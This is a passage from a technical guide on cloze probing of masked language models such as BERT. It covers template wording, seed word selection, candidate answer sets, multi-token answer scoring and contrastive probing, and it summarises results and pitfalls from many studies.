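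When the blank comes last, a full stop should follow it. Allyson Ettinger, in *What BERT is not* (2019), put a full stop and BERT's end-of-segment marker after every blank to show that the sentence ends there. Without them, "Birds have ___" could continue with "hollow bones". Ettinger described this cue as an advantage for BERT over models that use only the text before the blank, so comparisons between the two should mention it.

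### Natural sentences instead of templates

A tester can also skip templates and mask a word in a sentence written for another purpose, as LAMA does for ConceptNet. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 masked language models on ten English datasets, four with templates and six without. Seven of the models were general models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and the other nine had been trained partly or wholly on biomedical text. For each dataset, the models ranked all the names that occur as answers, including names several tokens long.

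Google-RE and T-REx both link their facts to Wikipedia sentences, so templates can be compared directly with natural sentences. On Google-RE, average top-1 accuracy over the 16 models was 2.5 percent with templates and 9.4 percent with natural sentences. On T-REx, the averages were 11 and 21 percent, and BERT-base scored 30 percent with templates and 52 percent with natural sentences.

The top-ranked models mostly stayed at the top. BERT-large came first on both versions of both datasets, and the same three biomedical models led on all the biomedical datasets, with or without templates. The lower ranks changed a good deal. On Google-RE, RoBERTa-base ranked twelfth with natural sentences and seventh with templates, while Bioformer, a biomedical model, fell from seventh to fifteenth. But Bioformer's score with templates was about 0.1 percent, or roughly six correct answers in 6,110, and ranks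 mean very little when scores are that low.

Shaier and colleagues also found that models often repeat the same answers when only the subject of a template changes, and that they do this less with natural sentences. They conclude that natural sentences give a higher lower bound on what a model knows.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that. Natural sentences can contain clues that a template leaves out. For example, one sentence with a blank for a singer's year of birth also gives the day, the city and the profession. BERT was also trained on Wikipedia, so it may have seen the same sentence and learned to restore it. For their own biomedical dataset, Shaier and colleagues avoided the second problem by using abstracts submitted after the newest biomedical model in the study came out. But that dataset has no version with templates, so it can't show how much of the difference on T-REx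 comes from sentences BERT had already seen.

### Practical rules

The accuracy of newer and larger models still depends on wording. In *Beyond Scaling* (2025), the accuracy of a model with 13 billion parameters on twenty templates for place of birth ranges from 2.3 percent for "[X]'s starting point was" to 21.5 percent for "[X] was born and raised in". *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) estimates the effect of question wording on recent small models. For Llama 3.2 3B, a template one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 74 percent, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only twelve templates.

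A tester should write several templates for each relation. BEAR already had three per relation, and Kissling and colleagues had ChatGPT write two more to better estimate how consistent a model's answers are across paraphrases. It helps to vary the grammar and the position of the blank, and then to read each template aloud with real subjects and gold answers filled in. This can catch ungrammatical sentences such as "Jens Evensen is Norway citizen."

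The report should give the average and the spread as well as the best score. Over the twenty birthplace templates, the average is 10.6 percent and the standard deviation is about 5 points, while "[X] was born in" alone gives 19.6 percent. A few strange templates pull the average down, so it isn't necessarily the fairer figure, and readers need to see the templates and their individual scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also counts how many templates get each test item right. This count is worth copying because two templates with the same accuracy may succeed on different items.

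Anyone who uses only the best template should choose it on facts that are not in the test, as Jiang and colleagues did. Suppose twenty templates all have a true accuracy of 10 percent and the test has 200 items. Each score then has a standard error of about 2 points, so the highest of twenty independent scores would average around 14 percent by chance alone. Scores on the same items are not independent, which usually reduces this inflation but does not remove it. The same rule applies to anyone who rewords a template by hand after seeing the test results.

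Jiang and colleagues' combination weights transferred well between BERT-base and BERT-large, with losses of at most 1.7 points, but less well to ERNIE, which has a different design, with losses of up to 3.6 points. A fair comparison between models either uses the same templates for every model or chooses templates separately for each, using the same training facts and the same amount of searching.

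## What are seed sets, and how do seed words cue the answer?

A template becomes a test item once a known word, the seed, fills its open slot. Some researchers put several seeds into one sentence to indicate which class of things the blank should name. Others start from words or word pairs they know to be correct and use these seeds to find good templates, in which case the seeds need not appear in the test. The term also has a separate meaning in programming, where a "random seed" is the number that starts a random-number generator.

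### One seed word in a template

The tester keeps the template fixed and changes the seed, and the answers should change with the seed. *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT* (Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2020) gives a small example with BERT-large. For "The capital of [X] is ___", the model gave the right city for Japan, France, Australia and the US, but gave Santos for Brazil. For "The color of the [X] is ___", it answered "yellow" for the banana, the avocado and the carrot, and "white" for the tomato and the kiwi. A tester who tried only the banana would have recorded a correct answer, although the seed seems to have had little effect on it.

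### Several seeds that indicate a class

A single word often belongs to more than one class. In *A Two-Stage Masked LM Method for Term Set Expansion*, Kushilevitz, Markovitch and Goldberg (2020) point out that "orange" and "apple" together suggest fruit, "orange" and "blue" suggest colours, and "apple" and "google" suggest technology companies. Similarly, "___ such as France, Japan and Peru" makes the class clearer than a sentence with one country.

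Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Empower Entity Set Expansion via Language Model Probing*, built a program called CGExpan on such sentences. It takes three names, such as the United States, China and Canada, and looks for more names of the same class. For each query it draws three names at random from its current set and one of six sentence patterns that Marti Hearst published in 1992:

- ___ such as China, India and Japan
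- such ___ as China, India and Japan
- China, India, Japan or other ___
- China, India, Japan and other ___
- ___, including China, India and Japan
- ___, especially China, India and Japan

BERT-base fills the blank, and the program keeps the three most probable words. It then puts a new blank in front of each, as in "___ countries such as China, India and Japan", which can produce "Asian countries" or "large countries". Class names can be up to three words long, and the program discards any that are not noun phrases. It makes 30 such draws in each round and pools the results.

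CGExpan ranks candidate class names by comparing BERT vectors, because counting how often each name comes up would favour short names. It turns each candidate into reverse queries, such as "countries such as ___", and compares BERT's vector at the blank with its vectors for the known entities, masked in real sentences. This gives one ranking of the candidates for each known entity. A candidate's score is the sum of $1/r$ over these rankings, where $r$ is its rank, and CGExpan chooses the candidate with the highest score. Candidates that rank below the chosen name for all three original seeds serve as negative class names. For Hebei, Shandong and Shanxi, the chosen name was "chinese province", and the negative names included "city", "country" and "state". CGExpan drops any entity that is closer to a negative name than to the chosen one.

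CGExpan sometimes chose a class name that was slightly off. For tuberculosis, Parkinson's disease and esophageal cancer, it chose "chronic disease" when the intended class was "disease". That name fits the three seeds about as well as the intended one, so the mistake is probably due more to the seeds than to BERT. Seeds that are too alike indicate a narrower class than the tester intends.

The class names helped overall. Zhang and colleagues measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when true members come near the top of a list. Across 40 seed sets from Wikipedia, the top 50 entries scored 0.902 with BERT's own class names and 0.859 without class names. Supplying the correct class names gave 0.891, so BERT's names worked about as well. These figures rate the finished lists, not BERT's first answer to each blank.

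Seeds can also be properties that together point to one thing. In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) gave models sentences such as "A ___ has fur". RoBERTa-large's top three answers were "dog", "cat" and "fox". With "is big" and "has claws" added, they were "cat", "bear" and "lion". With eight properties, the intended answer, "bear", came first. Over 266 concepts, RoBERTa-large's mean reciprocal rank (the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the intended answer) was 0.23 with one property. It rose steeply up to four or five properties and more slowly after that.

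Weir and colleagues took the properties from a survey and added them to the sentence in order, starting with those that the most people had named. Starting with the least often named of the same ten lowered the mean reciprocal rank by up to 0.2 for short lists, but made little difference for long ones. That makes sense, because the order determines which properties a short list contains, but only changes their positions when all ten are in the sentence.

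### Seed pairs that select templates

Jiang and colleagues chose templates by how often BERT correctly predicted the masked object of a known pair. Bouraoui and colleagues masked each word of the pair in turn. They started from $n$ seed pairs $(s_j, t_j)$, such as (Paris, France) and (Tokyo, Japan), and mined Wikipedia for templates much as Jiang and colleagues did, but each of their templates $\phi$ is a whole sentence with the pair's two words removed.

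To score a template, they insert every seed pair, not just the one it came from, and mask one word at a time. This gives $2n$ blanks. Let $T_j$ be BERT's top $k$ answers when $s_j$ is given and $t_j$ is missing, and $S_j$ its top $k$ answers when $t_j$ is given and $s_j$ is missing. The score is

$$\text{score}_1(\phi) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_j \in S_j] + \mathbf{1}[t_j \in T_j] \Big)$$

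With three pairs the maximum is 6. A template for which BERT finds all three countries but only two of the capitals scores 5.

This is expensive, because 45 seed pairs require 90 queries for every template. The cheaper version makes only two queries per template, using the pair $(x, y)$ from the original sentence. If $S$ and $T$ are the top $k$ answers for the missing first and second words, then

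$$\text{score}_2(\phi) = |S \cap \{s_1, \dots, s_n\}| + |T \cap \{t_1, \dots, t_n\}|$$

This counts how many of BERT's answers are seeds of any pair. Suppose the seeds include France, Japan and Australia, and the top five answers to "Paris is the capital of ___" are France, Italy, Japan, Europe and Spain. The second part of the score is then 2, even though Japan is wrong for Paris. The faster score therefore measures whether a template produces the right kind of word, while the slower one measures whether it produces the right word. Bouraoui and colleagues used the faster score to pick 1,000 templates per relation and the slower one to choose among them.

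They then trained BERT further to judge whether a completed sentence states a true pair, so their final results are not cloze scores. On a collection of word pairs from Google, the version that used its most confident prediction had an F-score of 77.0 with the best 100 templates, 75.0 with the best 50 and 65.8 with all 1,000. The best 100 also did best on two other collections.

The selected templates don't always state the relation. One for capitals was "Jefferson was residing in [X], while serving as American Minister to [Y]", which works because ambassadors usually live in the capital. The method also depends on finding sentences that reflect the relation. It did badly on pairs such as "accept" and "accepts" because people rarely write sentences about verb endings.

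### Why the worst seed decides

Kushilevitz and colleagues wanted sentences that suit every member of a class, such as the teams of the NFL, the American football league. They started from three seed terms, collected about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences containing one of them, and replaced the term with a blank. For each resulting pattern $m$ they looked up the rank $R(t, m)$ of every seed term $t$ in BERT's predictions. The score is the worst of these ranks, and lower is better:

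$$s(m) = \max_{t \in \text{seeds}} R(t, m)$$

The ranks below are invented to show how this differs from taking the average.

| Pattern | Ranks of the three seeds | Worst rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 9, 41 | 41 | 17.7 |
| B | 12, 15, 20 | 20 | 15.7 |
| C | 1, 2, 41 | 41 | 14.7 |

B is better than A by worst rank, although A has the two highest-ranked seeds of the pair. C would be best by average rank, even though one of its seeds is far down the list. A pattern like C often fits some other class. If the seeds are "dolphins", "bears" and "jets", the first two could rank very high in a sentence about wild animals and "jets" very low. All three should rank reasonably high in a sentence about a football match. Kushilevitz and colleagues used NFL names as a hard case because most of them have another, more common meaning.

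The drawback is that one bad seed can rule out a good pattern. A tester should therefore check each seed before the search, including whether it is in the model's vocabulary, because a word outside the vocabulary has no rank.

Kushilevitz and colleagues rank the patterns, then skip any that share more than half their words with one they have already kept. To find new members of the class, they use a weighted sum of log probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues do, with weights proportional to 1 divided by the worst rank. If A and B were the only patterns, B would get 67 percent of the weight and A 33 percent.

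For NFL teams, mean average precision was 0.98 with this selection and 0.91 with unselected sentences containing the seeds. For US presidents it was only 0.63, against 0.52 without selection. The method can rank only single vocabulary items, and "bush" is a poor substitute for "President George W. Bush". The scores are averages over three "random seeds", which here means three randomly drawn sets of seed terms.

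### Where seed words come from

Many testers take seeds from psychologists' norms, which record what large numbers of people write in response to a word. In one type, people list members of a category, and Hanna and Mareček's everyday words come from such lists. In another type, people list the properties of a thing.

Norms supply both the seeds and the gold answers, but people produced those answers by listing properties rather than filling in a blank. In Weir and colleagues' comparison, people listing what a bear has most often wrote "fur", then "claws" and "teeth". For "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", RoBERTa-large ranked "teeth" first, then "claws" and "eyes". Bears do have eyes, but people tend to list what sets a thing apart, and a sentence with a blank doesn't indicate that the answer should be distinctive.

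WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, offers far more words. In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2019) used it to build the WNLaMPro probe, which has more than 7,000 nouns for the category relation alone. For each noun, they took the categories up to three levels above its two most frequent senses. They left out very general categories such as "object", and kept a noun only if at least three of its categories were single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. A knowledge base such as Wikidata can supply names of people and places in the same way, but a random sample from it reproduces its oddities, such as the many Antarctic islands in LAMA.

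The source of a seed set can change the result. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) repeated a study of 178 seed sets, gathered from 18 papers, that researchers use to measure bias in word vectors. Lists of "female" words from different papers varied widely in their similarity to the word "unpleasantness", even though all the lists were meant to represent the same thing. The experiment didn't involve cloze probes, but it is a good reason to check a published seed set before reusing it.

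### Frequency, ambiguity and length

Schick and Schütze sorted their seeds by how often each occurs in a copy of Wikipedia. The table shows BERT-base's mean reciprocal rank, computed from the highest-ranked gold answer for each seed.

| Relation | Fewer than 10 occurrences | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category ("basketball": "game") | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| Same category ("samosa": "pizza") | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |
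| Opposite ("new": "old") | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |

Common seeds did best for every relation. The dip in the middle of the last row means little because the two lower groups have only 41 and 59 adjectives. For "A lime is a ___", BERT's top three answers included "fruit", but for "A kumquat is a ___" they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". RoBERTa, which was trained on much more text, did far better than BERT on the rare and medium groups, according to *BERTRAM* (2019). An average over all seeds depends heavily on how many rare words the tester included, so separate scores for each frequency group are more informative.

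Ambiguous seeds are harder to deal with. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews two earlier attempts to handle them. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) removed ambiguous words and had 576 left, but this is an unusual sample because so many everyday words are ambiguous. Hanna and Mareček put an example sentence with the intended sense before each item, and BERT's accuracy fell by about 5 points. Cao and colleagues instead accept answers for any sense of the seed.

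A seed can be several tokens long, unlike a single-token answer. But BERT may split a rare word in unhelpful places, as when it divides "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle". Rarer words tend to have more tokens, so keeping only single-token seeds also removes many of the rare ones. Comparing several models removes even more if every word must be in all their vocabularies. Cao and colleagues applied that rule to both seeds and answers, which left them with 1,340 word pairs for five relations.

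### A probe with 509 nouns

Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, tested whether BERT can name typical properties of things. Their seeds come from norms in which 725 people listed features of 541 concepts. They kept the 509 nouns with at least one feature that is a single adjective, such as "colourful" for a bouquet. The answer key has 1,592 adjectives, about three per noun, though 98 nouns have only one adjective and a single noun has nine.

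They wrote eleven templates, four with a singular noun and seven with a plural:

| Singular | Plural |
|---|---|
| a balloon is ___ | balloons are ___ |
| a balloon is usually ___ | balloons are usually ___ |
| a balloon is generally ___ | balloons are generally ___ |
| a balloon can be ___ | balloons can be ___ |
| | most balloons are ___ |
| | all balloons are ___ |
| | some balloons are ___ |

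Nouns such as "scissors" always got plural templates, and nouns such as "rice" always got singular ones.

BERT-large did best with "most balloons are ___", which put a gold adjective in its top ten predictions for 287 nouns, or 56.4 percent. BERT-base did best with "balloons are usually ___", which did so for 222 nouns, or 43.6 percent. Plural templates generally did better than singular ones. Apidianaki and Garí Soler suggest that plural templates are more natural, since "apples are red" is over three times as common as "an apple is red" in Google's counts of word sequences. The number of tokens can't explain the difference, because BERT splits 56.4 percent of the plural nouns (coincidentally the same figure) into several tokens, but only 28.2 percent of the singular ones. Splitting had a weak effect, which was statistically significant for only four of the eleven templates.

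The study's frequency baseline ranks the words that most often come directly before each seed noun in Google's counts. Its answers therefore depend on the seed, unlike those of the usual frequency baseline, which are the same for every seed. The study's baseline beat BERT-large when the model was given either of two singular templates, "is usually" and "can be".

Giving the same answer for every noun would have been a useful second baseline, because the gold answers are unbalanced. "Small" is a gold answer for 120 of the 509 nouns, so always answering "small" would score 23.6 percent at rank one. In a sample of 90 nouns with the "most" template, BERT-large's first answer was a gold answer for 15, or 16.7 percent. The two figures come from different sets of nouns, but BERT-large may well have done worse at rank one than a single repeated word. A tester can reduce the effect of this imbalance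 by limiting how many seeds share an answer, or by also reporting accuracy for each answer.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that BERT has only "marginal knowledge" of these properties. They add that the score could be too low, because writers rarely mention that bananas are yellow and the norms leave out many true properties. The answer key for "mittens" has "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT predicted colours and words such as "thick" and "thin". The result is better evidence of how well BERT matches the norms than of what it has learned about mittens.

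### How many seeds are enough?

The category test in *What BERT is not* had 18 seed words. BERT ranked the right category first for about 40 percent of them and in the top five for all. With 18 items, the standard error is about 12 points, so the true figure could easily be 25 or 60 percent. For the 56.4 percent score on 509 nouns, the standard error is about 2 points. Ettinger also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from such small sets.

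*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) enlarged two of Ettinger's other tests to 750 sentence pairs each, the negation test from 18 and the test of who did what to whom from 44. It tested 22 models, and performance was 20 to 57 percent lower than on the small sets. Chance can lower many models' scores at once, because they are all tested on the same sentences and a small set may happen to be easy. GPT-3 wrote the new sentences, so they may also differ in kind from the originals.

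### When a related word helps and when it distracts

People recognise "pilot" faster after reading "airplane" than after reading "table". Psychologists call this semantic priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, looked for something similar in BERT. They used 2,112 sets of three words from a large priming study with human subjects: a target, a related word and an unrelated word. They put "airplane." or "table." before a sentence such as "I wanted to become a ___" and compared the probability of "pilot". For a target $T$, a related word $R$, an unrelated word $U$ and a sentence $C$, they define facilitation as

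$$F = \log_2 \frac{P(T \mid R, C)}{P(T \mid U, C)}$$

A value of 1 means the related word makes the target twice as probable as the unrelated word does. Comparing the related word with an unrelated one is fairer than comparing it with no added word, since any extra word might change the prediction.

The added word helped less as the sentence became more predictable. Misra and colleagues measured predictability as the probability of BERT's top answer without the added word, averaged over BERT-base and BERT-large. Facilitation was largest in a sentence that gives almost no information, "the last word of this sentence is ___", and there it was strongest for synonyms, opposites and members of the same category.

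In very predictable sentences, the related word often lowered the target's probability. After the unrelated word "meteorite.", BERT-large completed "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" with "bacon" at 78 percent. After "pork.", "bacon" dropped out of the top five, and "eggs" came first with 20 percent. In a sentence about a young artist, "painting" had 79 percent after "champagne." but only 10 percent after "drawing.", a facilitation of about −3. In the second case, BERT-large gave "drawing" itself 88 percent. "Pork" did not become the top prediction in the eggs sentence, so competition from the added word can't explain every case.

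Misra and colleagues then counted a target as primed only if it was more probable with the related word than with either the unrelated word or no added word. By this rule, single related words primed BERT-base in fewer than half of the cases once sentence predictability reached about 70 to 80 percent.

Many templates contain little information apart from the seed, so the seed's associations can strongly influence the answer. For example, "Airplane." makes "pilot" more probable without stating any relation between the two. Adding a hint to a template can make predictions worse if the template already makes the answer very likely.

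*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and GPT-3 also give higher probabilities to words that resemble their context, but there is no direct evidence yet that the similarity itself causes this. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) extends priming tests to the grammar of generated text. In one of its manual checks, the increase in matching sentence structures was weaker, and not statistically significant, when the baseline was a different kind of sentence instead of no context.

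### Why template seeds must stay out of the test

The highest score among many templates is partly due to luck, and much more so when there are only a few seeds. Suppose a tester scores 1,000 useless templates on three seed pairs, and each of the six blanks has a 30 percent chance of a hit. If the hits are independent, the chance that one template gets all six is $0.3^6$, or about 0.07 percent, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 52 percent. That template would score 100 percent on its seeds but only about 30 percent on new pairs.

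A template can also be too specific to one pair. "The Eiffel Tower is in [X], [Y]" comes from a sentence about Paris and France, and BERT can probably predict "France" from "Eiffel Tower" alone. If so, testing the template on Paris would overstate how well it works for other pairs, such as Rome and Italy, where the tower doesn't help.

Bouraoui and colleagues therefore used 90 percent of each relation's pairs to find templates and train the model, and tested on the rest. One of their collections has 50 pairs per relation, leaving only five true pairs for testing, so the scores for single relations are rough. Kushilevitz and colleagues instead count the seeds as correct members of the finished list. For the 32 NFL teams, this means three correct answers are given in advance. Counting them is acceptable for comparing programs that all get the same three seeds, but it slightly inflates each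 score.

Schick and Schütze scored each test item by its best rank over all the templates for its relation, because they wanted to know whether BERT understands a word rather than one particular sentence. This method suits a comparison between rare and common seeds, but it overstates the score a tester would get without knowing the answers.

Keeping the seed pairs out of the test isn't always enough. If "new" and "old" are a seed pair for opposites, the reversed pair "old" and "new" should not be in the test either. Answers can also overlap, as when "small" is the answer for half of the seeds and half of the test items. When Apidianaki and Garí Soler trained classifiers on their nouns, they made sure that no adjective in the test had occurred in training. Someone selecting templates can do the same, or at least report separately how well the templates do on answers that none of the seeds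 had.

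## Which answers may the model choose from?

A probe's score depends on its candidate set, the words the model may choose from, as well as on its template and seed word. For "Birds have ___", BERT-large ranked "feathers" third, behind "wings" and "nests". If Petroni and colleagues had allowed only body coverings, such as feathers, fur and scales, the same model would have ranked "feathers" first. Most probes use one of four kinds of candidate set.

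| Candidate set | Example | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vocabulary | BERT | about 30,000 tokens |
| Tokens shared by all the models tested | LAMA | about 21,000 tokens |
| All answers that occur for the relation | Multilingual LAMA | about 150 names on average |
| A closed list drawn up for the test | BEAR | 5 to 60 names |

With either of the first two options, ranking the candidates takes a single prediction, but the gold answer has to be one token. Wiland and colleagues found that the case-sensitive version of BERT splits 32 percent of 194 country names into several tokens, and RoBERTa splits 88 percent. A shared vocabulary gives all the models the same candidates, but each added model can remove more facts from the test. Adding RoBERTa-base to a comparison on LAMA would remove 63 percent of the items in an average relation and every item about musical instruments.

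The remaining answers are very common words. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point out in *KAMEL* that the answers in LAMA's geographic relations are often countries or large cities, which are easier to predict than villages.

### Why a larger set makes rank one harder

Let $s(c)$ be the model's score for candidate $c$ and $g$ the gold answer. The rank of $g$ in a candidate set $C$ is

$$r_C = 1 + |\{c \in C : s(c) > s(g)\}|$$

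Adding candidates can put more words above $g$ but can't remove any, so $g$'s rank stays the same or gets worse. This assumes that a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates, which is true for BERT because softmax divides every token's value by the same total.

Chance accuracy also depends on the number of candidates. With $n$ candidates and one gold answer, a random ordering has an expected accuracy at $k$ of $k/n$, for $k$ up to $n$. At rank one this is 20 percent for five candidates, 1.7 percent for 60 and 0.005 percent for 21,000. Accuracy at ten is always 100 percent for lists of ten or fewer, so it can't distinguish between models there. Wiland and colleagues report only accuracy at rank one for BEAR because its lists are short.

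A model can score much higher when it has fewer options. GPT-2-large, a left-to-right model, scored 20.1 percent on BEAR's 1-to-1 relations with up to 60 options, but 49.0 percent when Kissling and colleagues gave it five options for the same relations. A large gap remains after correcting for chance with $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, which gives about 19 percent for the long lists and 36 percent for the short ones. No formula based only on the number of options can make such scores comparable, because accuracy also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. For example, Kampala is easier to tell from Thimphu than from another Ugandan city.

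A fair comparison between two models therefore needs the same items and the same candidate answers. A published score should come with the size of the candidate set and the score that a fixed or random guess would get.

### What a typed list gives away

In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) translated LAMA's T-REx and Google-RE facts into 53 languages to test mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. For the English template "[X] was born in ___", BERT-base predicted cities but mBERT predicted years. A year also fits the sentence, so the mistake is weak evidence of what mBERT has learned about birthplaces. The researchers therefore let the model choose only among names that answer some item of the same relation, a method they call typed querying. Rewriting the templates helped much less. When native speakers corrected and paraphrased the German ones,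 accuracy without typed querying rose only from 18.1 to 20.9 percent.

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, describe answering as finding the right type ("typing") and then choosing the best name of that type ("ranking"). Giving the model a list of candidates of the right type removes the first step. With such a list, BERT-base scored 39.6 percent on T-REx, compared with 31.1 percent in LAMA's original set-up on nearly the same facts. The frequency baseline scores 22.0 percent in both set-ups because it never predicts a word of the wrong type.

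They then gave the same lists to fastText, an older method that assigns each token one vector regardless of context. Their program averages the vectors of the tokens in the subject's name and picks the candidate whose vector is closest in direction to that average. It doesn't use the template, so it can't distinguish a person's place of birth from their place of death except through the candidate list. It still scored 41.2 percent, slightly more than BERT.

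That result needed a vocabulary of a million tokens, and with BERT's vocabulary fastText scored only 26.9 percent. BERT can also work out the right type of answer without a list, which is hard for fixed vectors. But the comparison shows that a model can reach a typed score of about 40 percent without using the relation stated in the sentence, because associations between names are enough once the list has ruled out answers of the wrong type.

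A typed list also does not remove a model's bias toward certain candidates. When queries asked where something was created, mBERT's most common answer was Italy in Italian, Germany in German and Japan in English, although the facts were the same. When Kassner and colleagues used the most common answer across languages, accuracy on the English facts rose from 35.0 to 41.1 percent.

### Filling several masks

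More than 75 percent of the facts in Wikidata involve names of several tokens, according to Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, a probe in 23 languages. To let a masked model produce such names, they put several masks in the template and compared three ways of filling them:

- Independently: the model predicts all the masks at once, so no prediction can take the others into account. Their illustration is "Barack Obama is a United of president by profession".
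- Left to right: the model fills the first mask, then predicts the second with the first word in place, and so on.
- By confidence: the model fills whichever mask has the most probable prediction, then predicts the remaining masks again. In the illustration it fills in "cabinet", then "minister", then "of", which gives "minister of cabinet".

The program can then replace single tokens until the answer stops changing. It also has to choose the number of masks, since supplying the correct number would give away part of the answer. For English, it tries one to five masks and keeps the answer with the highest sum of log probabilities. This choice causes many errors. Supplying the correct number raised accuracy by an average of 75 percent in relative terms.

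The table shows mBERT's accuracy at one on the English facts, in percent.

| Method | All answers | One token | Several tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Left to right | 13.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| By confidence | 13.6 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| By confidence, with beam search | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

Beam search keeps several partial answers and compares them at each step. It doubled accuracy on long answers compared with independent filling, but more than halved it on short ones, because it found longer phrases that the model scored higher. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", the single-token answer was "Spanish", while the best method for long answers produced "his own words", which completes the sentence well but is useless as a test answer.

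Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of predictions by hand and found that about 39 percent of the English ones were names of the wrong type, related concepts, non-words or uninformative words such as "him". They note that restricting the output to suitable names could prevent these errors.

### Scoring names from a list

Kassner and colleagues do this by scoring every name on the typed list. For a name $e$ with $l$ tokens $e_1, \dots, e_l$, they put $l$ masks in the template and average the log probabilities:

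$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log P(m_i = e_i \mid t_l)$$

Here $t_l$ is the template with $l$ masks and $m_i$ is the $i$-th of them. "Hamburg" is one token for mBERT, so it gets one mask, but the French "Hambourg" is two tokens and gets two masks. The model predicts the masks independently, as in the first X-FACTR method, but it can no longer combine half of one name with half of another. Averaged over the languages, accuracy on multi-token answers was 17 percent with typed lists and 3 percent without them.

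The average keeps long names from ranking lower merely because they have more tokens, but it can overcorrect. Suppose a one-token name has a log probability of −2, and the three tokens of another name have −3.5, −0.4 and −0.1. The second name ranks lower by total log probability (−4) but higher by average (about −1.3). The overcorrection matters most when the later tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones.

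### Retrieving medical answers by similarity

Medical answers are usually longer than one token. In *Rewire-then-Probe*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a probe called MedLAMA from the UMLS, a collection of medical databases with 3.6 million entities. Only 2.6 percent of MedLAMA's answers are single tokens. The probe covers 19 relations, such as "may treat" and "is encoded by gene", chosen after removing those that were uninformative or had unreadable names. Each relation has 1,000 queries, and each query has up to ten gold answers, with an average of 2.3.

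None of the earlier methods tested, including X-FACTR's, exceeded 0.74 percent accuracy at rank one or about 3 percent at rank ten. Contrastive-Probe, introduced in the same paper, converts the query and every entity into vectors and ranks the entities by how similar their vectors are to the query's, instead of using the output layer that predicts words.

BERT's vectors aren't well suited to such comparisons, so Meng and colleagues first tune the model briefly. They take 10,000 random sentences from its training text or a similar source and cut off the last part of each, usually half. "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes the query "Social-distancing largely [MASK]", with "reduces coronavirus infections" as the answer. The model has to match each query to its own ending among all the queries and endings in a batch of $N$. Tuning minimises

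$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{q}_i,\, \mathbf{a}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{\mathbf{v} \in B_i} e^{\cos(\mathbf{q}_i,\, \mathbf{v})/\tau}}$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ is the model's vector for a query, $\mathbf{a}_i$ is its vector for the matching ending and $B_i$ contains the vectors of the queries and endings in the batch. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and a small $\tau$ (0.03) makes small differences in it count for more. Matching halves move together and the others move apart. This takes less than a minute on two graphics cards.

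The table compares the method with averaged log probabilities. Both rank entities from the medical database, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Averaging, at one | Averaging, at ten | Contrastive-Probe, at one | Contrastive-Probe, at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| BlueBERT | 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 19.9 |
| BioBERT | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| PubMedBERT | – | – | 5.7 | 24.3 |

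The last three models were trained on medical text. PubMedBERT has no scores for averaging because its developers did not release its output layer. The often-quoted rise from 3 to 24 percent at rank ten therefore compares two different models. The largest rise for a single model is BlueBERT's, from 1.4 to 19.9 percent. In all these scores, an answer counts as correct only if it is in the database, and an expert check found that the database lacks some valid answers.

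### Does a tuned model still measure the original?

Meng and colleagues argue that the tuning teaches no medical facts and only makes existing knowledge easier to retrieve. They have good evidence for this. The tuning uses no facts from the probe, and ten different random samples of sentences gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points at rank one for PubMedBERT. Sentences from Wikipedia worked about as well as medical ones, and a minute of training on Wikipedia seems unlikely to teach a model which gene encodes which protein.

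But the score now also depends on how well each model learned to match half-sentences. Accuracy peaked at different numbers of training steps for different models and relations, but the published scores all use 200 steps, so a model that happens to peak near 200 has an advantage unrelated to its medical knowledge. Meng and colleagues say that choosing the stopping point fairly would require a separate validation set, and that it isn't clear what that set should contain.

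Similarity search can also reward shared words. "Magnesium chloride may prevent ___" has the answer "magnesium deficiency", which a model could find without any medical knowledge. On a harder subset that leaves out such queries, PubMedBERT's accuracy at one fell from 5.7 to 4.5 percent, while BERT's fell by about two thirds, from 2.0 to 0.7 percent. Running the same tuning on a network with random weights, like Zhong and colleagues' control, would better show how much accuracy remains without knowledge from the original training.

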